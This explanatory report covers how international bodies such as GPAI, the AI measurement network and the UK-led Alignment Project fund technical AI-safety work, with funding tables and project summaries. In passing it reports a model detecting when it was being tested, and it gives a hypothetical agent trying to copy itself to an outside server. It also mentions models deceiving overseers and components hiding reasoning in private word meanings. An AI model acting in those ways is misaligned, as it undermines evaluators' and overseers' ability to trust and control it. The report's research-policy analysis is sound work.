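# International bodies that fund technical work on AI risks, and how they relate to one another

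## What these bodies are and what they can pay for

Several international bodies bring governments together to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the money that passes through them or is connected with them pays for technical work, such as developing methods that make AI systems behave as intended and tests that show where they fail. The best known are the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), the Alignment Project and the European Union's programmes. GPAI is a membership organisation tied to the OECD, the Paris-based economic organisation of mostly rich countries. The Network links government institutes that test AI models, and the Alignment Project is a research fund led by the United Kingdom. United Nations agencies and regional groupings work alongside these bodies. The term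 "multilateral body" covers any organisation, network or funding coalition in which several governments or their agencies take part.

International funding for this research is recent. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues listed the jobs that international institutions might do and the organisations already doing each one. They named the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union for building consensus on risks, but no organisation for conducting or supporting safety research. They proposed an "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to gather researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They also warned that the project might struggle to get access to the models and might not justify drawing safety researchers away from the leading companies. Governments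 have since built looser arrangements than the one proposed.

### What counts as technical mitigation

Technical mitigation means research or tools that make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or that make the harm easier to detect or contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has nearly the same scope but leaves out single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars. It includes technical research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and excludes AI policy research. Its four areas are assessing risk, building systems safely, controlling them after release, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway.

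Alignment is the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes an alignment grant to Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta for measuring failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect. If a model fails once in a million requests, someone who runs 10,000 tests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Jiang will use statistical tools made for rare events, which should make harm easier to detect, so the grant meets the definition. A grant in the same batch, to Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, is a less clear case. Kahn will generate physics data with known properties to study how AI systems learn, generalise and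 scale, which is useful both to people who want safer systems and to people who just want more powerful ones.

A shared safety test, in which institutes from several countries run agreed tests on the same models, also qualifies. Testing doesn't fix a model, but decisions about releasing it depend on the results, and Ho and colleagues count evaluation as safety research. However, a test may not measure what it is meant to, because some recent models can detect when someone is testing them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

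A privacy-protecting data tool might let hospitals in several countries train one diagnostic model without any patient record leaving its hospital. It counts as work on AI risks because it makes a leak of personal data less likely. But it does nothing to stop anyone misusing the finished model, and it may make that model more capable by opening up more data for training. A total for spending on "AI risks" can therefore include both privacy tools and alignment grants, which address quite different harms.

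A policy guide for officials, such as a handbook for ministries that buy AI systems, may do a lot of good, but it does not count as technical work because it changes what officials do and leaves the systems as they were. A document can still count if it sets out a technical method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) sets out a method for running automated evaluations of large language models, so it belongs with the tests.

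Work can meet the definition and still change nothing, so evaluators distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is what a project produces, such as a set of tests. An outcome is what its users then do differently, such as running the tests and delaying a release. Impact is the resulting change in risk. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For child sexual abuse imagery, it says the science is comparatively mature and the main needs are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Funding another detector for this imagery may therefore produce an output but no outcome.

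### Four kinds of body

GPAI is an intergovernmental partnership whose members agree by consensus on a programme of work and a budget. Its secretariat has a permanent staff that carries out the programme, organises meetings, drafts reports and maintains databases. In the concept note for its merger with the OECD's AI work, GPAI (2024) planned to fund the secretariat mainly from the OECD's core budget, plus a yearly fee of €20,000 from each member that does not already pay into that budget. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* listed 46 member countries and the European Union in 2026. Eight of those countries are outside the OECD, so the fees would total about €160,000 a year if all eight paid in full. The partnership's technical centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo depend on money from Canada, France and Japan.

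The Network is made up of national agencies. Its founding *Mission statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) sets out joint work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion "in line with our mandates", and provides for no common budget. Each member supplies its own staff and takes instructions from its own government. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, which announced that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the Network's discussions (NIST, 2026). The Network can produce agreed methods and comparable results, but without its own budget it cannot give grants to universities.

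The Alignment Project is a coalition of funders that support a single call for proposals. The backers listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and philanthropic funders. Such a coalition can pay researchers directly, and this one made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in its first round. But it has no standing membership fee, so each new round needs new pledges.

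The European Union runs supranational programmes with their own budget. It awards grants under common rules, and no single member state can pick the grantee or withdraw its share partway through a project. The EU also takes part in GPAI, and the European Commission belongs to the Network.

### Four ways of paying

Bodies of the same kind can distribute money in different ways. In pooled funding, several funders pay into one budget and one process makes the awards. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, guidance for European research agencies that run joint calls, calls this a "real common pot": a central office holds the money, pays the projects and monitors them. In parallel funding, a "virtual common pot", the funders share a call or an agenda, but each pays and monitors its own grantees. Canada's part in the Alignment Project uses parallel funding. CIFAR, a Canadian research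 institute, runs the programme that gives four Canadian projects C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year.

An earmarked contribution to an international organisation comes with restrictions on its use. Under the OECD's definitions for development aid, the organisation's governing board may spend a core contribution as it sees fit within the organisation's mandate. Earmarking can be strict (limited to one project) or loose (limited to a theme). An in-kind contribution is staff time, computing, data or model access given instead of money. These categories overlap in official statistics. The OECD counts donor-country personnel as a strict form of earmarking and payments into pooled funds as a loose one.

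Suppose three invented countries, Avaria, Belmark and Corania, each put €1 million into a €3 million project to build tests that reveal whether an AI model is hiding dangerous abilities.

| Way of paying | What each country does | Who chooses the grantee | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Pays €1 million to a central office | A joint panel, which may give all €3 million to one team in Avaria | In practice nobody, once the money is in; a country can stay out of the next call |
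| Parallel | Keeps its €1 million and pays a team at home | Each country for its own share, often from a joint ranking | Any country, as far as its own grant contract allows; a third of the project then goes missing |
| Earmarked | Pays €1 million to an international organisation, for this project only | The organisation, within the donors' conditions | Any country, for instalments it has not yet paid |
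| In-kind | Avaria lends engineers, Belmark computing time, Corania data and model access | Nobody awards a grant; the partners agree who does what | Any country, by recalling its staff or closing access |

Pooling gives the panel the most freedom to choose the best proposal, but it is the hardest to defend politically because Belmark's taxpayers may end up paying for Avaria's scientists. ERA-LEARN warns agencies that they must accept this. Parallel funding avoids the problem, but good projects can fail for lack of money in the right country, as when the panel ranks three Coranian teams at the top and Corania can afford only one. In joint calls with EU support, agencies can reserve part of the EU's contribution for such cases, which ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* calls "gap filling". A late payment to one partner can also delay the whole project.

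### Why governments share the cost but keep control of the money

Suppose the finished tests are worth €1.5 million to each of the three countries. None would pay €3 million alone, but together they get €4.5 million of value for €3 million, so sharing makes sense. Once the tests are public, though, Avaria can use them whether or not it paid, and it does best if Belmark and Corania split the bill. Economists call tests like these a public good, and they call using them without paying free-riding. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold AI training data, applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that each developer has a reason to wait for someone else to produce the data that makes models safer. The strength of that reason depends on whether customers reward safer products.

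The Singapore Consensus adds that sharing need not put a competitor at much of a disadvantage. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders and still collaborate on aviation safety information, and an AI accident anywhere can set back everyone. That seems right for risk thresholds and testing standards, but much less convincing where the safety knowledge is itself dangerous. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argued that year for openness about how evaluators test, with exceptions for sensitive material such as chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets. Knowledge that nobody can safely publish is not fully a public good, and a government has good reason to keep it, and the people who produce it, at home.

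Governments also want these bodies to benefit their own research base. When the Government of Canada (2019) announced the Montreal centre as part of GPAI, it asked the centre to analyse how to strengthen the country's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI. The centre's purpose was therefore partly domestic, which is unsurprising because ministers have to justify the spending at home.

Parliaments vote on budgets and can later reverse their decisions. This is better documented for development aid than for AI safety. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* reports that earmarked money made up 45 per cent of what the main donor countries gave to multilateral organisations in 2024, and that national budget processes and domestic politics still largely shaped funding decisions. Total contributions fell by 15 per cent that year. Of 18 organisations that answered a survey question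 about cuts, 15 had received formal notice of them. Aid is a much larger and older field than AI safety, so these figures are only an analogy, but they show that pooling protects projects that already have their money without securing the next round of funding.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: Canada and France publish the structure of an International Panel on AI, the forerunner of GPAI.
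- 6 September 2019: The Government of Canada and Quebec announce the Montreal centre under the new name GPAI, with up to C$15 million over five years.
- 2020: GPAI launches with 15 founding members.
- December 2023: The agreement on hosting GPAI's secretariat at the OECD reaches its end date; talks on a successor have failed, and members back a six-month extension.
- 21 May 2024: Governments at the AI Seoul Summit release a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science.
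- 3–4 July 2024: GPAI and the OECD announce their integrated partnership in New Delhi, with 44 countries by the count of the OECD (2024).
- 21 November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launches in San Francisco with ten members.
- April 2025: Singapore hosts the scientific meeting that leads to the first Singapore Consensus.
- Summer 2025: Britain announces the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, its notice to applicants.
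- December 2025: The Network drops "safety" from its name and Britain becomes its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
- February 2026: GPAI's ministerial council meets in New Delhi.
- 20 February 2026: The Alignment Project, now at £27 million, announces its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries; the UK government promises a second round for the summer.
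- July 2026: The Network meets in Seoul and completes its first best-practice document.
- By August 2026: The UK AI Security Institute lists applications to the Alignment Project as closed and calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.
- Late 2026: Next on the Network's agenda is further best practice, with particular attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight.

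## The Global Partnership on AI and its centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo

Many of GPAI's practical projects come from its three centres. CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, first supported GPAI's expert groups on responsible AI and data governance. Inria, France's national computer science institute, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. NICT, Japan's communications research institute, opened the Tokyo centre in July 2024 to work on generative AI. According to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*, the Japanese government had proposed the centre in December 2023, two months after G7 leaders called for more joint projects with GPAI.

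### From an idea to a finished project

The centres work in a cycle of four stages, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. Experts and officials propose projects at an innovation workshop. Researchers then explore the ideas in the "lab". Governments and sponsors pilot the promising ones in the "incubator". In the "academy", the centres turn the results into training programmes and other teaching material.

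Before the Tokyo workshop of May 2025, the organisers surveyed experts and stakeholders and chose four themes: AI in the Global South, compatibility between governance frameworks, multilingual AI and open-source AI. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, 44 per cent of them from government agencies. Over two days, 12 groups drew up proposals. One was for "living labs" to collect and share good practice in using AI, mainly to help countries with weaker AI industries. Another was for a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and tests of how well AI systems respect different cultures.

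In June 2025, the centres reported the results to GPAI's Plenary, where all members sit. Both ideas then became new projects in the 2026 work plan. Participants also proposed a detailed comparison of the world's AI governance frameworks and better governance tools for open-source AI, but neither is among the 2026 projects the OECD describes.

CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités* for the year to March 2025 describes a two-phase project on government data. Researchers first mapped what data governments hold and what stops them from sharing it with AI developers. They then wrote a roadmap with checklists and governance templates, and tested it with Jigawa State in Nigeria, Türkiye's digital transformation office and Uruguay's e-government agency. They used what they learned to improve the roadmap, and the centres planned workshops on it for GPAI members in 2026.

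### Which work carries the GPAI name

GPAI's members must review each report in its official programme several times. GPAI described the process in a June 2024 concept note, written for its ministers, on the merger with the OECD's AI work. The secretariat first prepares an outline with the experts and takes it to the Steering Group, a smaller committee that advises but does not decide, and then to the Plenary. Once the secretariat has written the full text, the Plenary must approve and declassify it by consensus before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos.

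The requirements are much lighter for experts or centres that want to work outside the programme. They tell the members about their proposal through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of an affiliated brand. The note mentions no veto at this stage. The centres now run such work as "GPAI Associated Projects", which the partnership does not pay for from its own budget.

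If the Tokyo centre wanted to publish a test showing that a company's chatbot leaks personal data as an official GPAI report, it would need the agreement of every member, including the government of the company's home country. Publishing the test as an Associated Project would require three weeks' notice and funding from elsewhere. This second route is better for urgent or politically awkward work, but nobody could cite the result as the agreed view of more than 40 governments.

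The centres can also work through official channels. Each has a seat on the Steering Group and may propose practical projects to the Plenary, but it attends the Plenary only as an observer and has no say in the decision.

### Who pays the centres

The merger did not change the centres' core funding, which is national money spent on work done in the name of an international body. The centres add to it by finding sponsors for particular projects, and the concept note allows extra money or in-kind help for projects that contribute to the official programme.

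CEIMIA gives the most detail. By March 2025 it was taking part in projects worth more than C$12.1 million in total. Of this, C$3,998,596 was seed funding, which gets a project started, and C$8,144,361 was scale-up support, the additional money or partnership contributions that the project then attracts. Each dollar of seed funding therefore brought in about two more. The total is the value of the projects, not CEIMIA's income.

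CEIMIA also lists its main contributions. The last column of the table applies the definition of technical mitigation.

| Source | Amount (C$) | Purpose | Technical mitigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.6 million | Data justice and data trusts | No: mainly governance |
| United Kingdom, over three years | 2.1 million | A database to help reach net zero emissions | No: technical, but aimed at climate change |
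| Singapore | 1.5 million | Demonstration of a privacy-enhancing technology | Yes |
| Research centres in four countries | 584,000 | Collaborative partnerships | Depends on the project |
| Philanthropic donors | 475,000 | Work with Canadian experts or poorer countries | Depends on the project |
| International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Canada | 435,000 | Projects supporting low- and middle-income countries | Depends on the project |
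| Source not given | 200,000 | Making French-language content easier to find online | Borderline |

Data justice concerns how fairly people are treated when others collect and use data about them. In a data trust, a trustee manages data on a group's behalf. Both matter for AI, but neither changes how an AI system behaves.

The net zero database, Weave, holds more than two billion rows of smart-meter data from over two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it. It helps researchers use AI against climate change, which is different from reducing the risks of AI. The French-language project is harder to classify. Its researchers developed a measure of how visible local works are in a streaming service's recommendations, which could help detect a real harm, that recommendation software crowds out smaller cultures.

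Singapore's contribution, about 12 per cent of the C$12.1 million, is thus the only large item that clearly paid for technical mitigation. The items in the table add up to roughly C$8.9 million, which is more than the scale-up figure, so presumably some of them count as seed funding.

Funding has grown slowly. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* for the previous year lists more than C$3.5 million in seed funding and more than C$7.7 million in matching support, so their total rose by less than C$1 million in the year to March 2025. The only named contribution that changed was Britain's funding for data justice and data trusts, which rose by C$300,000.

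Funding for the Paris and Tokyo centres is harder to quantify. The OECD says all three centres receive national funding but gives no amounts. Hodes and Corruble's *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025) names three funders, again without amounts, for a map of AI risks that was part of the Tokyo centre's main project in 2024: the centre itself, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. According to NICT's *Development of a Toolkit on AI Safety* (2025), the centre and the Dubai school still had to clarify their rights and how to share the costs in April 2025, two months after they had presented the results in Paris.

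### What the 2026 work plan contains

The OECD puts the number of Associated Projects in the 2026 work plan at nine but describes only seven.

| Project | What it involves | Technical mitigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling responsible AI solutions | Experts mentor teams that are building AI products | No: training |
| Government Data Sharing Roadmap | Workshops and tools for public institutions | No: policy tool |
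| VIADUCT | Reports on how data holders and AI developers can share training data | Possibly in part |
| AI@Work Labs Network | Joint research on how AI changes employment | No: social research |
| Student communities | Competitions, field research and dialogues for students | No: education |
| Multilingual and multicultural AI | Datasets and models for under-represented languages and cultures | Partly |
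| Living labs for impact | An online platform for good practice in using and governing AI | No: a repository |

VIADUCT's researchers combine technology, economics and law. Any method they develop that lets developers train on sensitive records without seeing them would qualify as a privacy tool, but a standard contract for selling data would not.

The multilingual project has a better claim to count as technical mitigation. A model trained mostly on English may misunderstand speakers of other languages or repeat stereotypes about them, and a test that exposes these failures is technical mitigation like any other safety test. The Tokyo workshop's proposal included such tests, but the OECD's description of the 2026 project mentions datasets and models and no tests. A new dataset for a small language might reduce unfair treatment, or it might only open a new market.

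That leaves two partial cases out of seven. The mentoring project could also have an indirect effect, since a mentor may persuade a start-up to fix a biased model. But the centres would be paying for the advice, not for the start-up's technical work.

### The privacy demonstration with Singapore

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people use data without seeing all of it. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 30 and 8 patients with a new infection and want to know the total, but none may reveal its own number. The first hospital picks a secret random number, say 700, adds its 12 and passes 712 to the second. The second adds 30 and passes 742 to the third. The third adds 8 and sends 750 back to the first, which subtracts 700 and announces a total of 50. No hospital has seen another's figure, although the first and third could work out the second's by comparing 712 with 742. Practical systems use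 stronger versions of this idea and can add up adjustments to an AI model instead of patient counts.

Even a published total can reveal information about one person. If it rises from 50 to 51 on the day a well-known politician checks in, people will correctly infer that the politician was the person added. Differential privacy deals with this by adding a little random noise to the published total. More noise protects people better but makes the count less accurate, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

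GPAI's data governance experts began looking for a good use for privacy-enhancing technologies in 2022. According to the OECD's *Overcoming Data Barriers via Trustworthy Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), they finished a scoping study that July with support from Capgemini, a consulting company, and chose data sharing for pandemic resilience. The choice makes sense because countries need one another's health data in an outbreak but have strong legal and political reasons not to share it. GPAI partnered with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre delivered the demonstration, and the team wrote up its lessons.

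CEIMIA calls this the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate the technology. In the previous year's report, it more modestly called it an "introductory technical demonstration", which seems about right. A demonstration can show that a method works on one problem with one set of data. A health ministry would still need legal agreements, compatible records and trained staff in several countries before it could rely on the method in a real outbreak.

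GPAI chose the problem and brought the partners together, Singapore provided the money, and a Singaporean centre did the work. IMDA's *What are Privacy Enhancing Technologies?* lists the demonstration as one case in a national "sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out these tools with approved suppliers. In July 2026 IMDA launched a second version with technical guidance and grants, and Galvez (2026) reports in *Singapore pushes PETs for trusted ASEAN data sharing* that IMDA is also preparing a study of the technology with other South-East Asian governments for early 2027. Singapore might well have done all this without GPAI, so the second sandbox probably shouldn't be counted as an outcome of the demonstration.

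### The SAFE project

The Tokyo centre's Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project dealt more directly with advanced AI. NICT's *SAFE Project* sets out three planned steps: identify existing work on AI safety, assess whether it is effective and feasible, and present solutions to GPAI's members and partners. The centre invited about 400 OECD and GPAI experts to take part and selected 18. They first met in October 2024, held seven working group meetings, and stopped at the end of the year. They produced two reports and a searchable database.

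The database maps risks and the methods that people have developed against them. According to Hodes and Corruble, who led this part of the project, the team reviewed academic papers, company documents and existing collections such as the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook. They sorted the risks into a hierarchy, from broad categories such as misuse and loss of control to specific dangers. They then wrote an article on each risk or solution using a standard template, put it through several rounds of review, and tagged it by type of harm, type of AI and when the solution applies, such as before or after release.

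An official worried about AI systems escaping human control could look up that category of risk in the map. She would find monitoring systems that flag unusual behaviour and containment methods that isolate a misbehaving system, as the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping* describes. She could also see who is working on them. IT Edge News reports that the map covers more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions.

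The team was unusually international for work on this subject. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, led the research, with contributions from Apart Research and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. NICT's *What is GPAI?* does not list China among GPAI's members as of April 2026, so the project included an institute from outside GPAI's member countries. The Dubai school has since expanded the map under the name GRASP, short for Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness.

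The map is a catalogue of other people's work, so it makes no AI system safer by itself. Hodes and Corruble present it as the result of the project's initial phase, which corresponds to the first of NICT's three steps. An entry shows that a method exists, but a reader would need separate evidence that it works, particularly on models newer than the entry. The map could still be useful to a donor with a few million dollars to spend, because the team also set out to mark where solutions are inadequate or missing. Whether it counts as technical mitigation depends on whether anyone uses it to decide what to fund.

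The other SAFE report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (2025), by Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, reviews how AI safety institutes, researchers and companies check their models. The methods include studying a model's internal workings to see how it reaches its answers, attacking it to see whether its safeguards hold, and auditing its failures. The review draws on tests that others had run. It finds that the institutes' approaches vary with national budgets and culture, and that the institutes concentrate on the immediate effects of generative AI. It also finds that engineers, regulators and policymakers use words such as "safety" and "alignment" in different senses. Two institutes that define "safe" differently can therefore test the same model, agree on the facts, and still reach opposite conclusions.

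Cortés and colleagues also call for clearer labels on AI-generated content, so that people can choose between human and machine work. A labelling rule is policy, but it can be enforced only if somebody can tell which content came from a machine. A reliable detector would count as technical mitigation, as would a better classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories such as hate speech and ordinary argument. Both kinds of tool miss some of what they should catch and flag some of what they should leave alone, and a stricter tool usually misses less but wrongly flags more. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fake images and wrongly flags 2 per cent of real ones. If 1 image in 100 is fake, then out of 10,000 images it will flag 95 fakes and 198 real photographs, so about two-thirds of the images it flags will be real.

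The branding of the SAFE reports can also be confusing. Both have "GPAI SAFE Project Report" on the cover, and NICT's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025) calls SAFE a direct OECD project. Yet both reports open with a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not have to approve them and that readers should not take them as the members' position. The reason given is that the experts had planned the reports before the merger. NICT announced their publication on the OECD's website in September 2025. For work from this period, such a notice is a better guide to a report's status than the name on its cover.

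### The case for applied projects, and what they leave out

The centres argue that principles need testing in practice. They build projects around real use cases, invite members to pilot the tools, and use what they learn to inform GPAI's policy discussions. The OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop* presents the combination of consensus policy work and exploratory projects as the partnership's strength. This view has some merit, because a government learns more about the obstacles to opening its data to AI developers by trying it than by reading a report. The projects also reach countries outside GPAI, including Nigeria and Uruguay, which hosted two of the three pilots for the data roadmap.

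Still, very little of the portfolio addresses the risks of the most advanced models. The main exception, SAFE, ended after about half a year. None of the seven projects described for 2026 is about detecting whether a model deceives its overseers, keeping it under control, or stopping people from using it to build weapons. The annual workshops have also moved away from the subject. According to CEIMIA, AI safety was a theme at the Paris workshop in May 2024 but not among the four themes in Tokyo a year later. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) reports that the workshop in Brazil in May 2026 focused on AI literacy, international cooperation frameworks, data sovereignty and cultural diversity.

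Nearly all of CEIMIA's C$12.1 million should be left out of any total of spending on the dangers of advanced AI. The centres could still fairly defend the projects by saying that they never set out to test frontier models, which takes privileged access and specialised staff, and that a biased hiring tool or a leaked medical file harms people today.

National funding makes a change of direction less likely. CEIMIA describes the 2026 workshop topics as reflecting Canadian priorities and intends to align its future work with Canada's next AI strategy. But Associated Projects don't need the Plenary's approval or money from its budget, so an outside donor could pay for more work on advanced models, as the Future of Life Institute did when it supported the SAFE map.

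## How the Alignment Project funds research across borders

The Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, a subject almost absent from the GPAI centres' plans. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also coordinates the Network, launched the fund on 30 July 2025 and runs it with money from governments, companies, philanthropists and investors. Researchers in any country can apply, but only the British, Canadian and Australian governments back the fund.

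### Who pays

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the fund's backers. The first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, two British public research funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the AI company Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three more private funders joined in February 2026.

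The new partners and additional pledges brought in £12 million, raising the total from about £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the whole fund. The announcement gives no amount for any other contributor, so it doesn't show how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

It is also unclear how much of the money has gone to researchers. In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the £27 million as "available". By August AISI said on the project's website that the first round had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The average award was about £450,000 if the whole sum went to 60 projects, and lower if AISI held some of the money back for a later round.

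### How AISI chose 60 projects

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote the call around two problems, which it sets out in *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is how to design systems that don't attempt them. For example, if an AI agent maintains a company's computer network, a separate program that blocks it from copying itself to an outside server addresses the first problem, and a training method that leaves it with no tendency to try addresses the second.

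The agenda splits these problems into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that an economist or a statistician can find a suitable question without knowing alignment research. Some questions are much more detailed than others, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes mainly to where its own staff and collaborators had worked. AISI also pointed applicants to research lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. AISI says seven outside experts "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund.

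The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the call was open to non-technical proposals that fitted the priorities. The total may therefore include some work outside the definition of technical mitigation.

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. After eligibility checks, AISI's "research sponsors" assessed each proposal, which had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver.

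The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. *How to apply*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed one week between the deadline of 10 September 2025 and the first-stage results. Reviewers who waited for the deadline would have had to assess about 160 applications per working day. They could have started on early applications sooner, and AISI may have taken longer than planned, but the timetable left little time for careful reading.

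AISI shortlisted 101 proposals. Each team then had about four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, who could comment on the methods, risks and budget. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and under the rules a Selection Board Panel made the final decisions.

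| Stage | Proposals | Share of all applications | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | 100% | – |
| Shortlist | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
| Grants | 60 | At most 7.5% | 59% |

The overall success rate was about 1 in 13, but a team that reached the shortlist had a better than even chance. Most of the selection happened at the first stage, where AISI's own sponsors reviewed 500-word summaries and rejected roughly 700 proposals. The independent panel never saw those proposals, so it could protect applicants from a sponsor's favouritism towards one project, but it could not reconsider an unusual idea that a sponsor had already rejected.

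The 60 successful projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government, so at least 34 of the 42 countries with applicants had no project funded. This could reflect the quality of the proposals, or most countries may have had only one or two. Applicant numbers for each country would help show which explanation is right.

### What a grantee receives

Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders may give more for larger projects. A grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries, software, data, travel and some overheads. Teams can also get cloud computing and regular advice from an AISI researcher, typically in monthly calls. Instead of a grant, a company may receive venture capital, which is money from private investors in return for a share of the business.

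AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for projects in the wider programme. Four months is very short for academic research, since hiring a postdoctoral researcher can take that long. AISI told applicants that they could add recruitment time to their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal just for doing so.

The project normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. A university that wins £360,000 for a year and spends it evenly must therefore cover £30,000 in salaries and other costs for the first month before it can claim the money back. A large university can easily do this, but a non-profit with three employees might need a loan. AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, so a small organisation that needs money up front would have to ask for an exception.

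Grantees own any intellectual property they develop, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that investors might have concerns about commercial or sensitive information. If a start-up keeps a safety method secret, other countries benefit much less from it.

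At the end of a project, each research team submits a report on its findings and deliverables, and the Alignment Project team checks whether the researchers achieved what they agreed to do. If a research team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

### Pooled and parallel money in one fund

The fund mixes pooled and parallel funding. Applicants answer a single call, but their grants may come from different funders. Each funder may score the full proposals by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. AISI does not negotiate its standard agreement, but other funders can issue different ones.

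| Contributor | How the support reaches researchers | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million, with Renaissance Philanthropy helping to administer it, for projects from the existing selection process | Pooled |
| CIFAR | C$1 million through its own programme, for four projects in Canada | Parallel |
| AWS | Cloud computing | In-kind |
| Venture investors | Money in return for a share of the company | Parallel, as investment |

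The four projects belong to the research programme that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Brooks counts them among the programme's 16 projects. Adding the Canadian programme's projects to the Alignment Project's would therefore count these four twice. The first year of grants costs C$660,000. Extending all four for a second year would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so the C$1 million would cover only two extensions, even if none of it went on computing or administration.

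OpenAI's contribution works more like pooled funding. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's $7.5 million grant as a way to fund more projects that the existing process had already vetted, and it doesn't limit the money to any country. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, is "supporting the grant's administration". That could mean paying the researchers itself or passing the money to someone else, so the money may never enter a common account. This makes little difference to the researchers as long as one process picks the projects.

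The mixture lets CIFAR tell Canadian ministers that its money stays in Canada, and it spares British officials from having to explain why a government grant went to a start-up that private investors could have backed. But it also makes the fund harder for outsiders to follow, because the headline total combines money that comes with different rules.

### What the projects study

The 60 projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Several try to predict or limit the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet, so their results are harder to check than those of a safety test on a current model.

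LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop "Scientist AI". Language models learn from web text that mixes facts with opinions, jokes and lies. LawZero wants its system to track where a statement came from and how reliable it is. If a forum post claims that a vaccine is poisonous, for example, the system should learn that someone made the claim, without learning the claim as a fact. This approach should also make the model less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human conversation.

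Scientist AI has two main components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. The approach depends on the written exchange accurately recording how the system reached its answer. If the two components gave ordinary words private meanings, a person could read the whole exchange and still misunderstand the reasoning.

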